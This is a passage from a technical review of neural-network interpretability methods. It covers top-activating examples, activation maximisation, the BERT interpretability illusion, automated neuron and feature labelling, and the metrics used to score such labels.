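But the test is very demanding. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three failures of each kind, and also made the final judgement. Many features with sensible labels might fail under the same conditions. Running the procedure on features with uncontroversial labels, such as a particular language, would show how much of the 100% failure rate comes from the test rather than the features.

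The counterexamples also don't show how often a feature is wrong in ordinary use. A feature that responds to "Let's break down" might have high precision for reasoning in a chatbot's answers, where the phrase usually introduces reasoning. It would still be a mistake to say the feature encodes reasoning, because the model can reason without activating it, and the phrase can activate it even when no reasoning follows.

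Using general text for comparison may have made the candidate features weaker than those in earlier studies. Step-by-step mathematics differs from web pages in subject, layout and tone, so many features could pass the first comparison because of these differences rather than because of reasoning. Comparing detailed solutions with direct answers to the same questions, as some researchers had done, would exclude more of these features. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast. A model could still represent reasoning across many features, which testing one feature at a time would miss.

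## What do the inputs that activate a unit most strongly leave out?

Most attempts to name a unit in an artificial network begin by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly. Ma and colleagues, for example, began by finding the words that most strongly activated each feature. Researchers can rank the items in a dataset by how strongly each one activates the unit, then look for a theme among the highest, known as the top-activating examples. Or they can use activation maximisation, in which a computer generates an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

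### Nine photographs out of a million

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of these methods, describes looking at a unit's top nine images as common practice. If the dataset is ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs, the person who names the unit sees 0.0007% of them, fewer pictures than a patient sees in the first minute of a recording session.

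A larger dataset doesn't make a unit's top images more representative. For example, a unit might have an activation between 9 and 10 for 50 photographs of lighthouses, and between 5 and 8 for 5,000 photographs of other towers. Its top nine images would all show lighthouses. In a dataset ten times as large, with the same mix, the top nine would come from 500 lighthouses instead of 50, so they would show an even narrower extreme. Yet the other towers account for nearly all of the unit's total activation, about 32,500 compared with about 475 for the lighthouses. Later layers of the network receive all these activations, so "lighthouse" would be a poor description of what the unit contributes.

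Nguyen and colleagues also point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from that photograph whether the bird or the branch matters. They add that the dataset may lack images that would reveal more about the unit.

### Generating an image from noise

Activation maximisation could solve the problem of the bird and the branch, because a generated image needs to contain only what raises the activation. Let a(x) be the unit's activation for an image x, and R(x) a penalty for looking unnatural. The computer searches for the image

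x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

which is the one with the highest activation after subtracting the penalty. It starts from random noise and changes every pixel slightly at each step:

new image = old image + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

The derivative ∂a/∂x measures how much the activation rises when each pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening one pixel raises the activation by 2 units per unit of brightness, and brightening another lowers it by 1, the computer brightens the first and darkens the second by half as much. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the steps. Training uses a similar calculation to change the network's weights, whereas activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

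Without the penalty, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but looks like nothing at all. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe three main ways of preventing this:

- Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This suppresses noise, but blurring also weakens genuine edges.
- Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep activating the unit.
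- Search only among images that a separate generator network can make, as researchers did with living neurons in monkeys.

All of these restrict what the image can look like, so the experimenter's choices still affect the result. Olah and colleagues order the constraints by strength. Without any, the images have little connection to the inputs the network receives in use. Very strong constraints make the search similar to looking through a dataset, and misleading correlations return. An image from a generator may look realistic, but it can be unclear which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generator.

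The search also tends to produce similar images even when it starts from different noise, so nine runs may produce nine variations of one image. The image may not be specific to the unit, either. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made for a classifier's "hartebeest" unit will probably also strongly activate its "impala" unit, because the two antelopes look alike.

### Random directions look meaningful too

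People can often find a theme among the images that activate a unit most strongly. To judge how much this shows about the unit, researchers need to check how often people would find a theme without a special unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made such a comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

A layer's response to an image is a list of numbers, one for each unit. To study a unit, researchers rank images by its number. Szegedy and colleagues also ranked images by a randomly weighted sum of all the layer's numbers, which amounts to picking a random direction in the space of activations. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, while those for one random direction shared a straight upper stroke or a rounded lower one. They found similar results for AlexNet and concluded that meaning lies in the space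 of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

They judged the images by eye and did not score them, so their results can't show that units and random directions are equally meaningful. Olah and colleagues found that random directions in image networks often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do, so units probably do have some advantage. But a theme among the top images is weak evidence that a unit is a detector, because an arbitrary mixture of hundreds of units can also produce such a theme.

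### Song titles, battles and things in pockets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, made the same comparison for text, then repeated it with different datasets. They recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google, at the marker that precedes each sentence in BERT's input. Researchers commonly use the activations at this marker to represent the whole sentence.

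The problem first became apparent with neuron 221. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of particular songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets would probably have confidently named the neuron after the pattern found there.

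To find out how common this was, the researchers ran all 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and set up a partly blind test:

1. They took ten sentences from one dataset. These were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random.
2. Two people looked for a pattern, which could be a shared subject, phrase or structure, or even a similar length. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.
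3. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

The table shows how often both people found a pattern.

| Dataset | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages for answering questions | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Wikipedia, random selection | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
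| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The readers therefore did not imagine most of the patterns they found within a dataset. Where both readers found a pattern, it also covered more of the top-activating sentences (nearly seven out of ten) than of the random sentences (about five out of ten). But neurons did no better than random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest difference.

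The patterns usually changed with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, after grouping those with the same meaning. This average probably comes from few neurons, because the table includes only five sets of Quora sentences for neurons. At most five neurons in the table could therefore have been judged on all four datasets.

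A second analysis covered far more cases by counting words. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences in a dataset by activation into five equal groups and checked whether each of 915 words and punctuation marks became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. If the groups were in random order, about 1.7% of the neuron-word pairs would show such a trend. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of pairs did, but only 1.9% did in all four datasets.

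So most trends in any one dataset are missing from at least one of the others. Some do seem to be general, since only about 0.5% of pairs would show a trend in all four datasets if the trends were unrelated. The most consistent trends were for the quotation mark and mostly common words, such as "can" and "is". Readers would be unlikely to notice such words as a theme in ten sentences.

### Where the illusion comes from

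Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. The first is that each dataset contains a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from, with high accuracy for most datasets. The sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset may therefore have little in common with those furthest along the same direction in another.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. If one question about a song lies far along a direction, several others probably lie near it and fill the top ten with it. Readers then see a theme that comes from the cluster, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs elsewhere. The researchers found support for this by comparing how similar the top sentences were to one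 another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means the two match completely, sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are small, so it is hard to tell how much of the illusion clusters explain.

The third cause is that readers differ in how many patterns they find. One found 56 per hundred directions, and another found 160, sometimes noting several for the same direction.

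The same unusual sentences also rank highly for many neurons. Among the Quora questions, one about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. A researcher who labelled each neuron separately could give the same label to dozens of them without realising that the same few questions were responsible. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of questions.

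They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets separately, because pooling them would be less effective. When they compared the top-ten activations from pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. The ten highest sentences in a pooled ranking might therefore all come from Quora, for example, and none from the novels.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

If a few extreme images describe a unit well, someone who has seen them should be able to predict its response to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this using units from GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images from the top of a unit's activation range and nine from the bottom, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit. The images they studied were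 either generated images or real photographs, which were included as a simple baseline. Ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with generated images, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

In the first experiment, units that the researchers had picked because their images looked easy to interpret were not significantly more predictable than random ones. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

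The new images were also photographs, which may have given the photographic examples an advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reply for anyone choosing a label, but generated images might still be better for predicting responses to unnatural images.

Generated images are supposed to separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. The photographs that most strongly activate a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will be full of dogs' faces, but a generated image might show only eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this should help. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different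 part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

| Task | With photographs | With generated images | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, after one strong example | 73% | 64% | Not tested |
| The same, after nine strong and nine weak examples | 91–92% | 72–82% | Close to 50% |
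| Choose between two covered copies, after nine strong examples | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

Generated images improved people's accuracy in the task with covered copies by only about seven percentage points, and they were no better than photographs. Mixing the two kinds didn't improve accuracy further. People could reach 60% without any examples, probably because covering the main object in a photograph often affects the unit's response. These results are strong evidence against the claim that generated images give people a special understanding of what causes a unit to respond, at least for this method and this network.

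### What a maximum says about everything else

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network processes generated images in the same way as photographs. They used output units because each has a known class. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for a photograph of a class and an image generated for that class. They scaled this similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0.

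The score was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that an image generated to represent a cat produced activations no more similar to those for a cat photograph than a pizza photograph did. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how networks process photographs.

The researchers accept that early layers will respond somewhat differently to generated images, which have unusual colours and textures, but argue that layers thought to detect object parts should still respond alike. Their conclusion about usefulness seems too broad, since participants who saw generated images predicted responses to photographs better than chance. The finding is still a serious warning that an image can produce the right output through unusual processing.

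They also proved a more general limit. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10. Someone who guesses 5 for every image will never be wrong by more than 5. Now suppose that person sees the images with the highest and lowest activations. For any rule they use to predict other activations from these, there is a network with the same two extreme images and values for which the rule is wrong by at least 5 on some image. Without further knowledge of the network, the extremes can't guarantee a better prediction than always guessing 5. They also can't guarantee that the person can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to 0 or to 10.

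Knowing that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes would help with that last question. But a full guarantee requires a function so simple that it hardly resembles a network, such as a linear function of one input. The proof concerns the worst case, and ordinary units may be much more predictable. Still, the proof shows that the accuracy of a label based on extremes depends on some regularity in the unit that the extremes do not establish.

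Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the images generated to activate its units are misleading, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They recommend using generated images to suggest hypotheses about a unit but not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples as well.

Words pose a further difficulty because nothing readable lies halfway between "sofa" and "couch". In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) let the search return any list of numbers that BERT could process, even one that matched no word. Across 924 neurons, the average activation was 42.5 for these optimised inputs and 1.3, or about 3% as much, for the best real word.

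The optimised inputs were also hard to translate into words. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.12. By the same measure, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

The experiment clearly shows that the strongest possible input can be unlike any input a unit receives in normal use. Baeumel and colleagues also take it as a sign that explanations based on words miss most of what a neuron encodes. It is at least as plausible that the other 97% of the range plays no part in BERT's normal work, because BERT never receives these in-between inputs when it processes text. Baeumel and colleagues also tested one word at a time, and a neuron might respond much more strongly to a word in a sentence.

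### Do weak activations keep the meaning of strong ones?

In the prediction experiments above, the researchers chose photographs from the extremes to make the task easy. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives evidence about the rest of the range. It covers 767 units from nine networks and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. People were right about 80% of the time when they saw photographs as examples and chose between extreme photographs. Units in larger and newer networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

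For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same examples but asked about photographs at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With generated images as examples, it fell almost to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs activate it more. Units that people predicted well in the easy task did not reliably remain predictable in the harder ones.

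This is the best evidence here that top examples poorly represent a unit's overall behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the unit responds to something different at lower activations. For a fur unit, a photograph at the 85th percentile might contain a little fur in one corner, which people could miss even though "fur" is the right label. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that activations formed a single smooth distribution, without a separate peak at the top. They infer that the unit probably behaves similarly across the range, but a gradual change in the mix of images can also produce a smooth distribution.

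Such changes do occur, as with CLIP's East Africa unit, which responded to different things at high and medium activations.

The same question applies to sparse autoencoder features. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), researchers who regard features as directions assume that an activation's direction encodes meaning, while its size loosely encodes intensity or uncertainty. On that assumption, a weak activation of a "French" feature means a little French, or possible French, but never something else. In a sparse autoencoder, each feature similarly adds a fixed direction to the reconstructed activations, and only the amount varies. But different kinds of text may still cause the feature's weak and strong activations.

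One reason that the text that activates a unit weakly might differ from the text that activates it strongly is that features can have overlapping directions. Some directions must overlap if a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose the directions for French and cooking overlap by 0.3. A cooking passage with a strength of 10 then produces a reading of 3 along the French direction, the same as a passage with a small amount of French. A threshold of 4 would remove both the false reading and the genuine weak one. An autoencoder may learn to separate the two better, but researchers have to examine the texts that cause weak activations to find out.

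In Ma and colleagues' test of reasoning features, counterexamples needed to reach only about half of a feature's maximum activation. A feature could therefore fail that part of the test even if all its strongest activations came from reasoning. Reporting the results separately for each level of activation would show whether a label was wrong at every level or only below the highest.

### Showing more of the range

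The simplest improvement is to show more than one image per unit. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, showing nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs instead of one strongly activating photograph raised accuracy from 73% to 91%. The same change raised accuracy only from 64% to 72% for generated images, perhaps because generated images for the same unit often repeat a pattern.

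Olah and colleagues try to prevent such repetition by adding a diversity term, so that generated images are rewarded for differing from one another as well as for activating the unit. In one case, a single generated image contained eyes and downward curves, so the unit looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. Dataset examples, which included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, broadly confirmed that the unit responded to this texture. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars.

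But requiring the images to differ from one another can add irrelevant details, including eyes. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the experimenter must decide how different the images should be and how to measure the difference. One alternative is to sort the training photographs into groups and start a separate search from the average image of each group. The searches are then more likely to find several things that activate a unit, but only if those things fall into different groups.

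Real examples have the advantage that researchers can choose them from any part of a unit's activation range, as Olah and colleagues note. For the unit that responds to lighthouses and other towers, the top nine images would all show lighthouses. Ten images drawn at random from everything that activates it would include no lighthouses about 90% of the time, because the other towers are a hundred times as common. Dividing the range into bands and drawing ten images from each would reveal both lighthouses and other towers. Researchers should also report how many images fall in each band, so that readers can tell a rare extreme from the unit's usual activity.

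Ten examples per band are enough to find common exceptions but not rare ones. If 30% of the images in a band don't fit the label, ten random examples will include at least one of them 97% of the time. If only 5% don't fit, the chance is 40%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 examples. Researchers would need to repeat this sampling in several datasets, for every band of every unit they wanted to name.

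## How far can automatic labels for units be trusted?

Researchers can sample every band of a unit's activations by hand for a few units, but not for a whole language model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in the layers that researchers usually label, so reading ten examples from each of five bands for every neuron would involve more than 15 million examples. Researchers therefore use programs that either choose a unit's name from a list of concepts or have a language model write one. Both kinds of program start from a limited set of inputs, so limited-stimulus bias can affect their labels too.

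### Choosing from a list

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes Network Dissection, the 2017 method behind the bus detectors discussed earlier, as a pioneer of the first approach. People first mark the area that each object covers in a set of photographs. The program then treats a unit as active wherever its activation exceeds a high percentile of all its activations. It calculates the overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), for every concept on the list and names the unit after the highest-scoring concept, provided the score passes the 0.04 threshold.

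Suppose a unit responds to zebra crossings. Its active area is 5,000 pixels, of which 4,500 lie on crossings. Crossings cover 6,000 pixels, so the IoU for "zebra crossing" is 4,500/(5,000 + 6,000 − 4,500), or 0.69. But if the list contains only "road", and roads cover 60,000 pixels including the crossings, the best available IoU is 4,500/60,500, or 0.07. That is above the 0.04 threshold, so the program labels the unit a road detector, although the unit is inactive on more than 90% of the road area.

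The photographs can cause a similar error. Because the threshold is a percentile, a fixed share of the area always counts as active, even if none of the photographs shows what the unit mainly responds to. The program then looks for a label that fits the unit's response to other things.

Later methods, such as compositional explanations, expanded the list of labels by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not", so a unit could be labelled "water or river". This helps with units that respond to several things, but having many more labels to try also makes it more likely that one will fit by luck. A list of 1,000 concepts produces almost a million pairs joined by "and" or "or". A combination that fits one set of photographs well may therefore fail on another.

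CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to measure how well each phrase on a list fits the images that activate a unit. People don't have to mark the photographs, so the list can be much longer, but CLIP's mistakes carry over to the labels, such as classifying a picture by a word written in it.

Researchers have applied the same approach to text by checking whether a neuron is active on words that belong to a concept. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared six ways of finding the neurons for concepts such as parts of speech. Researchers usually check such methods by training a classifier on the chosen neurons and measuring how well it recognises the concept. High accuracy is weak evidence that a method chose the right neurons, because 100 neurons chosen at random from BERT gave 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons chosen by four of the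 methods.

Fan and colleagues proposed checking whether different methods select the same neurons. The best methods shared more than 60% of their top selections, which makes it less likely that the selections are an artefact of one formula. However, the methods all used the same text. If nouns in that text are often capitalised, for instance, every method could select neurons that respond to capital letters.

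### Having a language model write the label

A written label doesn't have to come from a list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write one for each of the 307,200 neurons. In their method, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, also describe, one language model explains another:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which the neuron was active, along with its activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation.
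2. GPT-4 then reads passages without the activations and uses the explanation to predict them.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions are no help.

The scoring step improves on looking for a theme in the top examples because it tests an explanation's predictions. But the researchers still choose the passages for this test. They used ten per neuron, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random.

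The team knew that the labels had problems. Their list of contributions credits one member with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. OpenAI says in a shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

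*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to sparse autoencoder features. It found these features much easier to interpret than neurons and proposed ways to write explanations that hold in a wider range of contexts. Many researchers now look up such labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features.

### How a poor label gets a perfect score

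Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 of the 100,000 passages in a dataset. Of those 1,000, 200 are about penalty kicks and 800 are about corners, free kicks and throw-ins. The 50 strongest activations all come from passages about penalty kicks, so a language model labels the feature "penalty kicks in football". The dataset contains 250 passages about penalty kicks, so the label's recall is 200/250, or 80%, but its precision is only 200/1,000, or 20%.

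For simplicity, suppose the feature is either on or off for a whole passage. In a test with five top passages and five random ones, the label correctly predicts that the top five will activate the feature. It makes the wrong prediction for 850 of the 100,000 passages: the 800 other activations and the 50 penalty kicks that the feature misses. The chance that none of these is among the five random passages is 0.9915^5, or about 96%, so the label will nearly always get a correlation of 1, even though its correlation across the whole dataset is only 0.40.

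Other ways of choosing the passages give very different results for the same label:

| Passages in the test | What the label predicts | Predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 strongest activations and 5 random passages | On for the first five, off for the rest | Usually all 10 |
| 100 random passages that don't mention penalty kicks | Off | About 99 |
| 100 random activations | On only for penalty kicks | About 20 |
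| 100 football passages without a penalty kick, if 60 activate the feature | Off | 40 |

The football passages in the last row are hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the concept or its usual context but don't contain it. The random passages are easy negatives. Hardly any are about football, so they cannot show whether a feature responds to penalty kicks specifically or to restarts of play in general.

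### Testing GPT-4's labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels from the GPT-2 XL project. They drew these at random from the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all the labels.

To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the label. They also checked the sentences by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

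On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and 50% of the words that activated them fit the label. (Like *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall.) One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday".

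Huang and colleagues use a neuron that activates only on "2000" to explain how such labels can score so well. The label "years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong, but the scoring test reveals this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

Among the 300 labels, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with higher accuracy in the new test (the correlation was −0.1). But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide a relationship. The researchers also counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4's labels were meant to explain strong activations, so some of the errors may come from weak ones. Still, someone who reads only "days of the week" cannot tell that the label applies only to strong activations.

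Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from this sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations closely matched the relevant words had much more effect. No single neuron ever changed the answer, which suggests that part of the problem is treating neurons one at a time. But the success of the second method shows that the labels also failed to identify the more influential neurons.

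Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's label is "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether a response to lasagne counts for or against it. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) write labels in a structured language with fixed components. These labels matched ordinary ones in accuracy and were shorter and more consistent. Precise wording makes errors easier to recognise, but a label can still be wrong if it is based on too narrow a range of examples.

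### Making new images from the label

Huang and colleagues could easily write new sentences to fit a label. For image networks, Kopf and colleagues use a similar method, CoSy, which gives the label to an image generator as a prompt. CoSy then compares the unit's activations for the generated pictures with its activations for a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. The other is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, divided by the spread of activations in the control set.

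The method was tested on output units, whose correct labels are known. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the average AUC was 0.98 for correct labels and 0.47 for random ones. The classifiers also responded similarly to generated pictures and photographs of the same class, so the scores probably don't depend on oddities in the generated pictures.

Distinguishing a correct label from a random one is easy, though. Labels that are too narrow are a more common problem, and CoSy is poor at detecting them. Suppose a unit responds equally to all pets, and pets appear in 5% of the control photographs. With the label "pet", every generated picture activates the unit more than the 95% of control photographs without pets and, on average, as much as the rest, so the AUC is 0.95 + 0.05/2, or 0.975. With the label "poodle", every generated picture still shows a pet, so the AUC is again 0.975.

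A label that is too broad is easier to detect than one that is too narrow. If a unit responds only to poodles and the label is "pet", many of the generated pictures will show cats and other dogs, and the score will fall.

Newer methods also use generated pictures to write labels. *LINE* (2026) repeatedly proposes a label, generates pictures of it and revises the label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks a proposed label against the neuron's activation, and reports better results than Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and four other methods on two image networks. Methods that generate pictures don't depend on a fixed set of photographs, but a program that starts with "poodle" and generates only poodles may never reveal that the unit also responds to cats.

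### Scores that miss obvious mistakes

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 scores for judging labels, most of them from earlier studies. They started with a label known to be correct and the list of inputs it applies to. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the list, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which makes the label too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it had to do so for more than 90% of units in each test, with both real networks and idealised units.

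The table shows how often some of the scores fell for units in real networks, using this report's definitions of precision and recall.

| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| Difference between averages, as in CoSy | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99% | 100% |
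| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation on all inputs, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and area under the precision-recall curve. The most common practice is to check whether a label fits the strongest activations. This measures only precision, so a label never scores lower for being too broad.

Most of the failures occur because units are inactive on most inputs. Suppose a feature activates on 0.1% of inputs, and the extra-labels test doubles the share of inputs the label covers to 0.2%. Half of the covered inputs then don't activate the feature. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating inputs that the label includes and the share of non-activating inputs that it excludes. It falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the label still excludes 99.9% of the non-activating inputs. F1 and IoU ignore the inputs that the label correctly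 excludes, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This problem especially affects sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be inactive on most inputs.

A second experiment tested how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known concepts. Correlation again did best, averaging 0.88 (1 is a perfect ranking), but it averaged only 0.66 when calculated from top and random inputs. This is good evidence against the sampling that Bills and colleagues used, although units with known concepts are likely to be simpler than most.

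Real labeling mistakes usually involve related concepts, such as "animal" for a dog unit, rather than inputs added or removed at random. The researchers therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. They describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient. A score that passes both can still measure only how well a label fits the dataset. If a dataset contains no corners or free kicks, "penalty kicks" could get a perfect correlation across all its passages.

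### What the unit does to the output

All the labels so far describe what activates a unit. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a label should also describe what the unit makes the model more likely to write. One of their features activates mainly on text about competition in finance and business, and makes the model more likely to write words about war. This suggests that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" would leave out the feature's effect on the model's output.

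They tested two methods that start from the output. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

The first method, VocabProj, uses LayerNorm, the model's usual rescaling step. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random pieces of text, and records which tokens' scores change most. VocabProj needs no input text, so it avoids one source of limited-stimulus bias. But it can describe only features that favour recognisable tokens, and would work poorly for a feature that represents a word's position in a sentence.

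The researchers compared these labels with ones based on top-activating examples in two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model containing it continued openings such as "I think". They then gave another model the label and three sets of continuations, and asked it to pick the set produced with that feature strengthened.

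Labels from top-activating examples generally did better on the input test, and labels from the output did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. This makes sense, since each kind of label uses the same kind of evidence that its test measures. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests.

Even the best labels left much of the output unexplained. The judge picked the right set about 66% of the time for features from the model's main stream of activations, and 45% to 50% of the time for features from its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Random guessing would give 33%. If the judge guessed whenever a label was no help, the labels helped for about half of the main-stream features and about a fifth of the MLP features. The researchers acknowledge that the output test is noisy, so noise may explain some of the failures.

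The input test is also lenient. Its five neutral sentences can be unrelated to the concept, so "penalty kicks" would pass easily in the football example. Doing well on inputs also may not mean doing well on outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that, in the 2024 study of millions of features, several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on changing the feature.

The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar, and in 23% they described different but compatible aspects of the feature. In another 23% the output label was more general. In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation, although both had passed. Using only one of the labels for such a feature will probably mislead someone.

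### Features that seem dead

Some features, called dead features, never activate on any text in the dataset used to label them. They make up as much as 29% of the features in some autoencoders for Gemma-2, Google's language model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and used the output methods to suggest words and sentences that might activate them. These activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from the MLP layers.

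The result shows that a feature can seem "dead" only because the dataset lacks an input that activates it. Similarly, some of the unresponsive neurons in patients might have responded if the researchers had shown the right picture. But it's less clear that all the revived features matter. In 73% of the successful cases, the input was the marker that begins a text, followed by one token. Only 12% of the features responded to a sentence written by a language model. A feature that activates on a lone token, but never in a large body of ordinary text, may have little effect on how people experience the model.

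### The same sentence in another script

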